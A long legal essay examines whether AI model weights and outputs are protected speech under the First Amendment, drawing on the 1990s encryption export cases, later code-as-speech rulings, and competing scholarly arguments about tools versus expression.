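Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that took up fewer than four printed pages. The State Department controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data so that nobody can recover the original. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd. Snuffle was partly a political argument against it, showing how easily a programmer could turn any such function into an encryption system.

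In June 1992 he asked whether he needed a license to publish it, and the department said he did. In October 1993 it told him that his academic paper about Snuffle was also a defense article. It withdrew that claim only in June 1995, four months after he sued, and Patel found the episode "disquieting."

Her April 1996 opinion contains the passages that advocates quote most. The government had argued that source code was conduct because its purpose was to make a computer do something. Patel found no meaningful difference between a computer language and German or French. She wrote that recipes and repair manuals are speech even though they are useful, and that so is the music on a player piano's roll, even though the roll directs the instrument rather than a musician. She also described object code, the machine-readable translation of a program, as a kind of language.

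The ruling was much narrower than those passages. The government had asked her to dismiss the suit, and she had to decide only whether Bernstein's claims were serious enough to continue. She held that source code was speech and that the court could hear the case, and said she was deciding nothing else of substance. In an endnote, she left open whether low-level languages, which are closest to the machine, count as speech.

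In December 1996, Patel struck down the State Department's licensing rules as an unlawful prior restraint in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. President Clinton had meanwhile moved regulation of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote its own rules. Patel struck those down too in August 1997, partly because they treated encryption software more harshly than other software. She barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein but suspended her order while the government appealed.

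In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel affirmed her decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first concluded that the rules were closely enough connected to expression for Bernstein to make a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole and not just its use against one person. She reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. Bernstein had filed statements from many experts that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs, and the government had not rebutted them. Fletcher also rejected the argument that any "direct functionality" removes protection, remarking that the Supreme Court would then have begun its analysis of David O'Brien's draft-card burning by asking whether the fire had kept him warm.

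The licensing system then failed because it lacked safeguards. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests," with no more specific standard. They had ninety days to decide or refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Nobody could appeal the final decision to a court. Fletcher found that the system fell well short of the *Freedman* requirements for film censors.

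Fletcher kept the holding narrow. The panel did not decide whether the rules were content-based, so it never chose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and Fletcher added that much of it "surely is not." It also expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle involved none and nobody had submitted evidence of object code's expressive uses in cryptography. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger the country, but it would certainly argue that about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

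Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought that nearly everyone else wants it to encrypt messages. He therefore regarded exporting it as conduct, like supplying the parts of a machine. Nelson thought Bernstein might still win a claim about his own scholarly use, but could not have the whole system struck down. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion, but acknowledged that Nelson had a point about the code's functional side and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

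Fletcher's opinion stood for less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, according to the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and the appeals court returned the case to Patel in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

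Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. He announced that the government had told the court it would not enforce several of them, and the journalist McCullagh (2002) circulated the announcement in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. Patel dismissed the suit in 2003, but accounts differ on the date and the legal ground. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes a July ruling that Bernstein lacked standing to sue, while McCullagh (2003) reported a dismissal in October. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, gives the ground as ripeness, meaning that the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide. In all of these accounts, the case ended without a final ruling on whether the rules violated the First Amendment.

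### Junger's course website

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs came under its encryption controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but not the same chapter in electronic form. The trial judge, James Gwin, upheld the rules in 1998, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas."

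The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, unanimously reversed the trial judge in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. Martin wrote that the code's practical function still matters when a court later weighs the government's reasons for regulating it.

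Martin discussed those reasons in terms of intermediate scrutiny, and he required more of the government than Richey had. The government must show that the harms it fears are real and that its rule will reduce them. He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but the evidence before him did not settle whether it did in this case. He did not decide whether the encryption rules were constitutional. Because they had just changed, he sent the case back for Gwin to consider whether Junger could challenge the new version.

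The American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represented Junger, said in *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* that the ruling was the first by a federal appeals court to extend First Amendment protection to programming languages. That was correct only because the other appeals court that had done so had withdrawn its opinion six months earlier.

### The 2000 rules and what is still binding

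Under rules the Commerce Department issued in 2000, people no longer needed a license to publish encryption source code, as long as they emailed the government by the time the code became public. In a 2002 brief in Bernstein's case, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, government lawyers explained that the same arrangement covered the corresponding object code, and argued that the dispute was now "a very different case." They were right. The change gave publishers of encryption software most of what they wanted, and it benefited the government by ending the litigation before a higher court could decide whether the Constitution required it.

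Only two of these decisions still bind other judges. *Junger* binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, which must treat source code as protected speech. Martin's opinion does not settle how much protection source code gets or discuss whether object code is speech. *Edler* binds federal courts in the western states, but it concerns the arms rules on technical data and partly favors the government. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion is not precedent, and Patel's and Richey's rulings do not bind other judges. Lawyers may still quote all of them for their reasoning, and appeals courts elsewhere have since agreed that code can be speech, most prominently in a 2001 case about software for unlocking DVDs.

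Most of the leading American AI companies are in California. A developer there who wanted to publish weights would be in the Ninth Circuit, where the best-known opinion in favor of treating code as speech is no longer precedent.

### From encryption to AI models

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, applied the same principle to AI in a 2026 statement. It was responding to an executive order that, by its account, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable and led the company to shut both down. EFF conceded that AI models "raise new questions" and that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation. But it argued that restricting access to models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did, especially when officials act without clear and fair standards.

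The order did not concern published weights, since Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so EFF's statement is more persuasive about official discretion. EFF believed the government was punishing a company that had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. It pointed out that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing before release. Fletcher had warned in *Bernstein* that officials with unlimited discretion over licenses can punish speakers they dislike, and that speakers who know this keep quiet. An AI company could raise that objection even if the court doubted whether weights are speech.

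EFF also says it has traditionally opposed restrictions on publishing "non-classified software." A law that made dangerous weights secret from creation would classify them, so the group's experience with encryption does not quite apply to such a law.

In March 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the software company Mozilla and nearly fifty other organizations and scholars wrote to the Secretary of Commerce about the benefits of open models for innovation, competition, research, civil rights and security. These are policy arguments, but they would also matter in court, because a judge applying intermediate scrutiny has to ask how much valuable activity a ban would suppress. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, endorsed the letter on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that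 favors new technology, and added a constitutional argument.

Chilson and Whitehair start from Patel's player piano analogy. They argue that weights, like object code, communicate information to a computer, and that they can be speech even though the recipient is a computer. Sites that host models, developers who build on them and users who write with them also have speech interests at stake. Chilson and Whitehair further argue that a rule requiring developers to train a model to answer certain prompts in officially preferred ways before release would be content-based and face strict scrutiny.

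The last argument is strong, because such a rule would dictate the content of answers. The comparison with object code has less legal support than they suggest. They write that *Bernstein* explained that object code is "likewise protected expression," but Patel's remarks on object code were not part of her holding, and she left open the question of low-level languages in the same opinion.

### Are language models made of speech?

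Michel Paradis, a lawyer and lecturer at Columbia Law School, takes a different route to strict scrutiny in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He objects to grouping weights with code because an AI system's algorithms are instructions, while its weights are the data that the instructions act on. Courts have generally given only intermediate protection to instructions, such as guides to evading taxes or making drugs. He thinks a language model's weights deserve more because they encode a representation of a huge body of human speech.

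Paradis adds that people shape this representation. Developers choose the training text and decide how much each part counts, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expressive activity, even though algorithms do this on a vast scale. He sees no principled reason to treat the selection of training text differently.

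Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars reply that no human writes weights or can read them. Paradis answers that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable either, yet courts protect the content they carry. He concedes that a language model abstracts from its sources far more than a music file does and doesn't reproduce them faithfully, but he finds no existing legal rule that makes these differences matter.

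The difference between a model and a compact disc or a social media feed seems likely to matter to a judge, though. A disc carries a song that somebody recorded, and a feed shows posts that somebody wrote. People who download a model get a tool that produces new text, most of which its developer never imagined, rather than the training text or a selection from it. The developer's choices do influence what the model writes, so a law against models with a particular political slant would surely face strict scrutiny. But a law against publishing models that can design pathogens would apply equally to models of any political slant.

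Paradis also moves too quickly from "speech" to "strict scrutiny," the most demanding constitutional test. He argues that the test applies to laws on the size or design of language models because such laws resemble laws on the tone of a piece of music. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a case that Richey relied on in *Karn*, the Supreme Court upheld New York City's control over the volume of concerts in Central Park. Music is fully protected speech, but the city won under a more lenient test because it aimed to limit noise, not to control what anyone played. So even if weights are speech, courts might apply the same lenient test to a threshold based on computing power.

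His argument is also limited to language models, as he says himself. He assumes that a model trained on protein folding gets whatever protection scientific data gets. Some of the biological risks that worry officials come from such specialized models, so the government could restrict those models without having to answer his main point.

### The public's right to receive

The arguments so far concern the developer's right to speak. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) starts with Americans' right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has upheld many times. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that if readers may receive a foreign adversary's magazine, they may also receive a language model's output,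 even if no human composed it.

Barthold writes about the output of AI systems, not weights, and the law is unsettled even for output. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's words were speech. The case later settled.

*Smith v. California* (1959) offers the best support for extending the argument to weights. Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for any obscene book in their shops, even one they had never read. The Court struck down the ordinance because cautious booksellers would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A ban on publishing weights would similarly take away a model's harmless answers along with the dangerous ones.

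The government can reasonably reply that the public can still put the harmless questions to a closed model. Barthold also acknowledges that the right to receive information did not prevail in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court recognized that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist but let the government keep him out of the country. The argument would still help a developer by giving the people who download models their own claim, which doesn't depend on proving that the developer meant to express anything by publishing billions of decimals.

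### From readable code to unreadable numbers

Both appeals courts in the encryption cases protected source code mainly because people read it. Fletcher emphasized that programmers write it for other people to read, and Martin called it their preferred way of communicating. This reasoning doesn't apply to weights, because even a specialist can't follow the ideas in a file of 70 billion numbers by reading it, as they could follow Bernstein's idea by reading Snuffle.

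Object code resembles weights in that people can hardly read it, but it is a translation of something a person wrote. Patel stressed this when she observed that an object program still contains the text of its source program. The player piano's roll likewise contains a tune that somebody composed. Weights come from training, and there is no readable version from which they were compiled. So even if a court protected object code, which neither appeals court did, it could still refuse to protect weights.

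Weights are also much harder to print than source code. The 1990s rules did not cover printed books, so Karn could send the source code abroad on paper, and Bernstein's program would have fitted in a short pamphlet. At a thousand numbers to the page, a 70-billion-weight model would fill 70 million pages. The government could therefore ban the file while still allowing every readable account of the model, including the research paper and the source code that defines its architecture. Richey counted it in the government's favor that Karn could still spread information about cryptography by other means. The developer can correctly answer that the weights contain information that no paper about them conveys, but in doing so also concedes that the file's value lies in running it.

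Weights could still be protected. The Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code is speech because it lacked evidence, and a developer could try to supply such evidence for weights. Fletcher valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test whether the author's method worked. Published weights let researchers check a developer's claims in much the same way, and some scientists also study weights directly to learn how models work. A court that heard this evidence might well find that publishing weights is expressive when one researcher does it for others. It would then face Nelson's objection that most people who download the file have no interest in studying it. Martin answered that objection by protecting the code and considering its function afterward, and his reasoning would suit weights better than Fletcher's emphasis on readability.

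The part of *Bernstein* that applies most easily to model weights is the panel's objection to a licensing system with vague standards, no firm deadline and no access to a court, which has little to do with readability. A law that kept weights secret until an official chose to release them would have the same defects. The panel thought these defects invalidated a licensing rule whether or not it was content-neutral, and all three judges agreed that the government's purpose was irrelevant at that stage. The Supreme Court's 2002 decision on Chicago park permits has since weakened that reasoning for content-neutral rules. A developer must also show that publishing weights is closely enough connected to expression before invoking any of these protections.

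The law's scope could also matter. The government asked the panel to limit Patel's order to source code so it could keep controlling object code and encryption devices. The panel declined because the regulations covered all of these in the same provisions, and a court could not rewrite them line by line. Congress could avoid that problem by writing a law that covers only weights. If it put training code, architecture and weights under a single license, a developer could challenge the law as a restriction on readable code, which *Junger* already protects, and a court might strike down the controls on weights too.

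## The case that weights are tools and not speech

In the spring of 2024, a coalition led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla wrote to the Commerce Department that export controls on model weights could violate the First Amendment. A few days later, Rozenshtein (2024), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that publishing weights is usually not speech. He generally supports open models and was not proposing a ban. But if he is right, Congress could forbid the release of a dangerous model almost as freely as it forbids the sale of dangerous machines.

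### From source code to weights

Rozenshtein thinks the slogan "code is speech" misreads *Bernstein*. In his view, the case established only that code can be speech. He would protect code when people use it much as they use ordinary language or musical notation, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He admits that code falls along a spectrum with no clear dividing line.

He draws support from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticized *Junger* around the time of the decision. The Sixth Circuit had protected source code because it is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. Kerr answered that everything is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about itself, so the court's reasoning erases the distinction between speech and conduct. A student would learn more about a new kind of padlock by taking one apart than by reading the inventor's book about it,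 so under that reasoning the padlock would be speech. Robbing a bank would also be speech, because it is the best way to learn about bank robbery.

Rozenshtein then argues that people load weights into a computer, which uses them to process an input, and seldom share them to express an idea. Even a skilled engineer cannot read the numbers, as Rozenshtein shows by printing a toy model's weights next to its source code. To understand a model, people have to run it or analyze it with sophisticated software.

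He concludes that weights fall "comfortably on the non-speech side of the line." Mark and Scher expect courts to agree. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues that sharing weights is conduct, because people do not use weights to communicate.

The first step, the test that weighs expression against function, is the weakest. The test is Rozenshtein's own reading of the cases, and *Junger* points the other way, since the court there weighed the code's function only after finding that the code was protected. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, adds in *Software Is Speech* (2026) that the Supreme Court has never recognized a lesser category of "functional" speech. A judge could still accept both points about source code and find that weights are not speech at all, because no programmer wrote them.

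Kerr's padlock comparison works against a developer who says that people can learn from weights how the model works, because people can also learn from a lock how the lock works. But Kerr limited his objection to cases where the only information conveyed is about the thing itself. A language model's weights, unlike a padlock, also let a user retrieve a good deal of information about other subjects, such as corn, chemistry and the French Revolution. The comparison therefore doesn't refute Paradis's claim that weights represent a vast body of human writing.

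### Langvardt's list

In *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle* (2023), the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt looked at cases in which software companies argued that "code is speech." He counted nine rulings since 2000 that went beyond the pleadings, the opening stage at which a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. The government's position won in all nine. The losing parties had distributed software for breaking copy protection, exported a nuclear reactor simulator to Iran, marketed a program that told investors when to trade, or tried to publish files for 3D-printing guns.

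The record is a little less one-sided than it looks. Some of the rulings, including both on printed guns, came early in a case and decided only whether to temporarily block a law or official decision. The list also ends in 2023 and includes no AI model. Langvardt calls *Bernstein* the only case in which a court applied strict scrutiny to a rule on code, although the panel never chose a level of scrutiny. Even so, a developer who relied on the slogan alone would probably lose.

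Langvardt attributes the pattern to the government's purpose. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government wins, when officials want to control what software does, but courts apply strict scrutiny when officials want to suppress what people express through code. He thinks the encryption rules of the 1990s raised real First Amendment concerns because the State Department's whole aim was to keep useful knowledge from foreigners, and because the rules burdened scholars who wanted to teach and publish.

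Under that explanation, the argument that weights are tools supports an ordinary ban on release better than it supports making them secret from creation. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data because of what people could learn from it, and a similar statute for AI would have much the same purpose. A ban on releasing models that can break into computer networks is easier to describe as a rule about function.

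It would also require government lawyers to argue that a file contains dangerous information, to bring it under a secrecy statute, and that publishing it communicates nothing, to keep it outside the First Amendment. Both can be true, since a file may contain information that its publisher does not mean to express, but a judge would notice the tension between them.

In *The Doctrinal Toll of Information as Speech* (2016), Langvardt gave a further reason for keeping technology out of free speech law. He doubted that First Amendment lawsuits on behalf of products such as digital currencies would cripple regulators, because he expected judges to weaken the amendment's tests so that ordinary economic regulation could survive. He expected judges to then apply the weakened tests to ordinary speech. Courts had already borrowed from rulings on adult entertainment when they decided cases about code.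 If he is right, people who care mainly about books and newspapers have a reason to hope that weights don't count as speech.

### Who is speaking when a model answers?

In June 2024, Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib of the University of Houston and Doni Bloomfield of Fordham, defended California's Senate Bill 1047 against First Amendment objections in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. They argued that weights fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct. The test asks whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it, but nobody composes the weights or can understand them by opening the file.

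Salib and colleagues make a similar argument about outputs. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about. It can also say that Paul is the best Beatle, even if the user and everyone at the company disagree. They conclude that such an answer is not a communication from one person to another.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that a model's outputs are not the protected speech of anyone involved. The developer builds a system that can produce almost any statement, and no more speaks through it than parents speak through their children. The user asks a question to get something new, so the answer isn't the user's speech either. The model itself has no constitutional rights. The corporation that owns it has rights only through the people in the corporation, and none of them is speaking.

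A developer who could not show that a weights file is speech might still argue that the First Amendment protects it because people need it to produce speech, much as a newspaper needs a printing press. If the model's answers are nobody's speech, they can't support that argument, and the developer has to rely on the rights of people who read the answers or who use the model to write something of their own.

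Several parts of the argument are open to challenge. The test for a particular message is stricter as written than as courts apply it. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court said that speech can be protected even if its message can't be summed up neatly, because otherwise the First Amendment would not cover Jackson Pollock's paintings. A developer who can't say what message the weights convey could therefore still have a claim. But developers don't choose individual weights the way Pollock chose where to throw the paint.

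*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, dismisses the search for a human speaker as a "misguided side quest." It argues that it would be odd to protect wordless conduct as speech but not actual words that convey information. It also notes that people's choices influence an AI's answer, including those of the user who writes the prompt and the developer who selects the training material and sets the limits.

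Salib's comparison with parents is a fair reply for most of a model's answers, because influencing what someone says is different from saying it. It is less convincing when a developer deliberately trains a model to take a position, such as refusing to praise a dictator. That refusal is at least partly the developer's own message, though a law aimed at pathogen design would not restrict it.

Branum (2026), who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects on practical grounds in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* Branum argues that a rule protecting human words but not machine words would require someone to tell them apart. Software cannot do this reliably, so websites might make everyone prove that they are human before posting, which would harm anonymous speakers. This is a serious problem for laws on chatbot text, but it hardly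 arises with a ban on publishing weights, because a person plainly did not write a 140-gigabyte file of decimals.

Branum's alternative, which would help developers more, is for courts to ask whose rights a particular law burdens. She thinks a developer may exercise editorial judgment in designing and distributing a model. She notes that the Florida judge who declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's words as speech still let the company assert its users' right to receive them.

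### When the dangerous function is explaining something

Salib and colleagues say that Senate Bill 1047 restricted weights "because of what they do," not because of what they express. That distinction is clear for some dangers. If a model breaks into a power company's network on its own, the damage occurs even if nobody reads the model's output.

The distinction between tools and speech is much harder to maintain when a model gives weapons advice, because its function is then to convey information. So the argument that weights are tools is weakest for the kind of knowledge that the nuclear precedent covers.

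Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that even if weights or outputs are partly expressive, the government could still restrict them, because the Supreme Court has allowed restrictions on speech that is integral to a crime or that materially assists foreign terrorists. They expect the most dangerous capabilities covered by the bill to fall into one of those categories. That may be true when a developer knowingly helps a terrorist group, but it is harder to argue when a developer publishes a general-purpose model for millions of strangers.

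### Trade secrets and published files

In *Intellectual Antiproperty*, which Lisa Larrimore Ouellette reviewed for the online journal Jotwell in March 2025, Bloomfield also uses the history of export controls to show that the government has long suppressed information created by private companies. During the two world wars, Congress let officials restrict trade, impose secrecy on patent applications and censor other information more widely. During the Cold War, the government dropped the wider censorship and concentrated on industrial property, meaning trade secrets and patents.

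As Jotwell recounts, the State and Commerce Departments can stop an American company from sharing controlled technology with its own foreign employees in the United States. The government has fined an Irish company for selling disk drives to China, because the drives involved American know-how. Bloomfield sees these powers as part of a bargain in which inventors get legal protection for their industrial secrets and patents, and the government can restrict what they do with the knowledge.

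The history fits closed weights very well. A company that guards its weights as a trade secret is much like a manufacturer with a secret process, and export controls on the file would not be new. The history fits open weights less well, because a developer who publishes a model gives up the secret and takes no part in the bargain. The government dropped most controls on information outside industrial property, which suggests that a ban on publishing weights would revive an older, broader kind of censorship. Ouellette asks whether limiting controls to industrial property is enough to prevent First Amendment harm, even for trade secrets and patents.

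In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. They wrote after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had disclosed that their models' biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts.

### Where this side accepts limits

Those who regard weights as tools disagree about how much First Amendment protection they should get. Rozenshtein would generally give the distribution of weights none, so a ban would need only a reasonable basis. In their joint article, Rozenshtein, Salib and Bloomfield call AI systems tools for composing or refining human expression, and accept that such tools get some protection, though less than speech itself. Salib compares AI systems to loudspeakers. He also accepts that Americans have an interest in hearing a speaker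 who has no constitutional rights, whether a foreigner abroad or a machine.

*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no free speech right to receive them. This position is hard to defend, because a law that stopped people from asking a chatbot about abortion or immigration would plainly be an attempt to control what they read, even if the model has no intentions.

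Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. He compares this to banning the sale of a video game, which would be unconstitutional even if the game's object code is not speech. But he thinks this exception rarely matters, because most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud, without needing the weights.

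His answer depends on those services staying available. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a government order in 2026 led Anthropic to shut down two closed models. If officials could restrict closed models and also ban publishing weights, users would have no alternative, and the ban would be much harder to dismiss as a minor inconvenience.

The other exception is releasing a model as a protest. A developer might upload a model to show contempt for AI regulation, much as O'Brien burned his draft card. Rozenshtein would apply the First Amendment, but he expects the government to win if its rule passes the *O'Brien* test. Salib and colleagues compare this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which a state may impose even if it stops protesters from burning effigies.

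Salib and colleagues also agree that courts would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. They describe safety rules that might fail even intermediate scrutiny, such as a policy of rejecting every developer's safety certificate without reading it. Senate Bill 1047 avoided that problem by letting developers release weights if they could reasonably rule out the worst capabilities. A statute that made all frontier weights secret from creation, whether or not they had been tested, would come uncomfortably close to rejecting every certificate unread.

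### Scientific data, interpretability and shared models

Rozenshtein himself raises the objection that unreadable numbers can still be protected if they are scientific data. Raw output from a seismograph or a DNA sequencer is also unreadable to the naked eye, and weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of their training text. He replies that people mostly use weights to make a computer do something, not as a description of the world.

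The reply is persuasive for a chatbot, since almost nobody downloads one to study the statistics of its training text. But many kinds of data also control machines. A terrain map describes mountains, and it can guide a missile. If use determines whether a file is speech, the same map could be speech when a geographer publishes it and a component when a weapons company ships it. A court could accept that result, but it would have to consider who is sharing the weights and why, and could not rule that weights are never speech.

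Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, challenges the claim that nobody can read weights. In 2024, Salib and colleagues wrote that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. The methods have since improved. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step toward the answer, Austin. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

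The need for an instrument to read weights should not disqualify them as speech, as Paradis's comparison with compact discs shows. But the Anthropic researchers observed a model as it ran and found a mechanism that training had produced, not a message that someone had left for them. Scientists similarly learn about past droughts from tree rings, even though tree rings are not speech.

Interpretability therefore weakens the argument from unreadability but not the argument from authorship. A court would be wise to rely on authorship, since the argument from unreadability depends on how well researchers can read weights. If they could locate a weapon design in the weights, the government could more easily show that the file contains restricted information, but would find it harder to maintain that publishing the file conveys nothing.

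Researchers also send one another weights to communicate findings. A scientist who claims that a training method makes models deceptive can share the resulting model for others to examine. Kerr's padlock comparison partly answers this objection, because the recipients learn about the model by taking it apart. Rozenshtein would add that academic papers and human-readable source code remain free. Neither point fully answers the objection, because the weights let other people test the claim that the paper reports.

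A judge could protect that kind of exchange without striking down a ban on general release. Judge Nelson suggested much the same for encryption code in his *Bernstein* dissent. Much would then depend on which kinds of sharing the law banned. An ordinary ban on publication could leave scientists free to send a model to named colleagues who agreed not to pass it on. A secrecy law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act could make it a crime to give the file to any unauthorized person, including a colleague who wanted to check the result.

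## How courts have separated working code from expression

Since 2000, American judges have usually accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld the restriction on it. The most influential example is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which Judge Jon Newman of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled on a program for unlocking DVDs.

### The DVD program

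Film studios scramble the films on DVDs so that only licensed players can play them. In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player and wrote DeCSS, a program that saves an unscrambled copy. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, covered the story on his website that November and attached the program as both source code and object code. He said that leaving it out would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans trafficking in tools for defeating copy protection. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that carried it.

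On appeal, Newman agreed with Corley that code can be speech. He went further than the appeals judges in the encryption cases by including object code, because the evidence showed that experienced programmers read it. He added that a work's difficulty doesn't affect its protection, so a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. In his view, instructions are speech when they convey information to a person, even if a computer also carries them out.

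He nevertheless upheld the order. A recipe has no effect until a cook reads it and decides to follow it, but a program can run at a single click, even for somebody who doesn't understand it. DeCSS therefore had a speech component and a functional one, and Newman held that the Act restricted only the functional one. He compared the Act to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them. The order therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, and it did, partly because Corley had suggested no narrower way to stop the program from spreading instantly around the world.

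Publishers can often argue that they aren't responsible for what strangers do later, but Kaplan rejected that argument for DeCSS in a passage that Newman quoted at length. Kaplan wrote that once such a program is online, the only rational assumption is that somebody will use it, and that every recipient can pass on perfect copies. Government lawyers defending a ban on open weights would surely quote the same passage. But DeCSS had a single function, whereas most people who download a general-purpose model do something harmless with it. The Act also covers only tools that are mainly designed or marketed for circumvention, or that have little other commercial use, and a general-purpose model would not fit any comparable definition.

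A year before *Corley*, the same court decided *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), about a program called Recurrence that issued signals to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had not registered as trading advisers, and they argued that the signals were speech. They had told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing." The court held that signals meant to be followed mechanically were not protected speech, though it accepted that they might have been speech to a customer who treated them as advice to consider.

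*Vartuli* suggests a distinction that could matter a good deal for AI. A chatbot's answer to a question about a contract resembles advice, because the user reads it and decides whether to believe it. When a model operates a computer on its own, nobody reads its commands first, and under *Vartuli* those commands get little protection. However, the same weights can produce both the answers and the commands.

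### Reading code to find out what it does

Mark and Scher worried that AI rules would look content-based because evaluators test a language model by reading its text. A 2022 decision from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, makes that less of a problem for the government. Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to sell a device that could record protected video and to publish its code so that others could improve it. Judge David Tatel held that the copyright act was content-neutral even though somebody has to read Huang's code to see what it does. He relied on a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year about billboards in Austin, Texas. City inspectors had to read a sign to learn whether it advertised something at another location, but its message didn't otherwise matter to them.

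Huang lost under intermediate scrutiny because his device would have made one of the main protections for digital video useless. The court did not have to decide whether his code was speech, because the government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive. The government also conceded that Huang's co-plaintiff, the computer scientist Matthew Green, could lawfully publish a book containing enough code for a reader to assemble a circumvention tool. In the 1990s, officials had treated Philip Karn similarly, restricting his disk but not his book.

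The court went further in 2024, when it rejected a challenge to the Act as a whole. It held that the ban on circumvention itself regulates conduct and does not involve the First Amendment, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*.

Tatel's reasoning fits a test of hacking ability very well. The evaluator gives the model a practice network, sees whether it breaks in, and looks at the code only to confirm what happened. The reasoning is a poor fit for a test of weapons knowledge, in which the evaluator reads the model's answer to judge whether it would teach somebody to make a pathogen, so the information in the answer is what the government wants to restrict.

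### Files for printed guns

The longest dispute over code since *Corley* concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Like model weights, the files are data that do nothing until other software and a machine use them.

In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down while officials decided whether the arms export rules covered them. They later concluded that the rules covered six of the original files and several new ones, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication. The company sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction so it could publish during the case.

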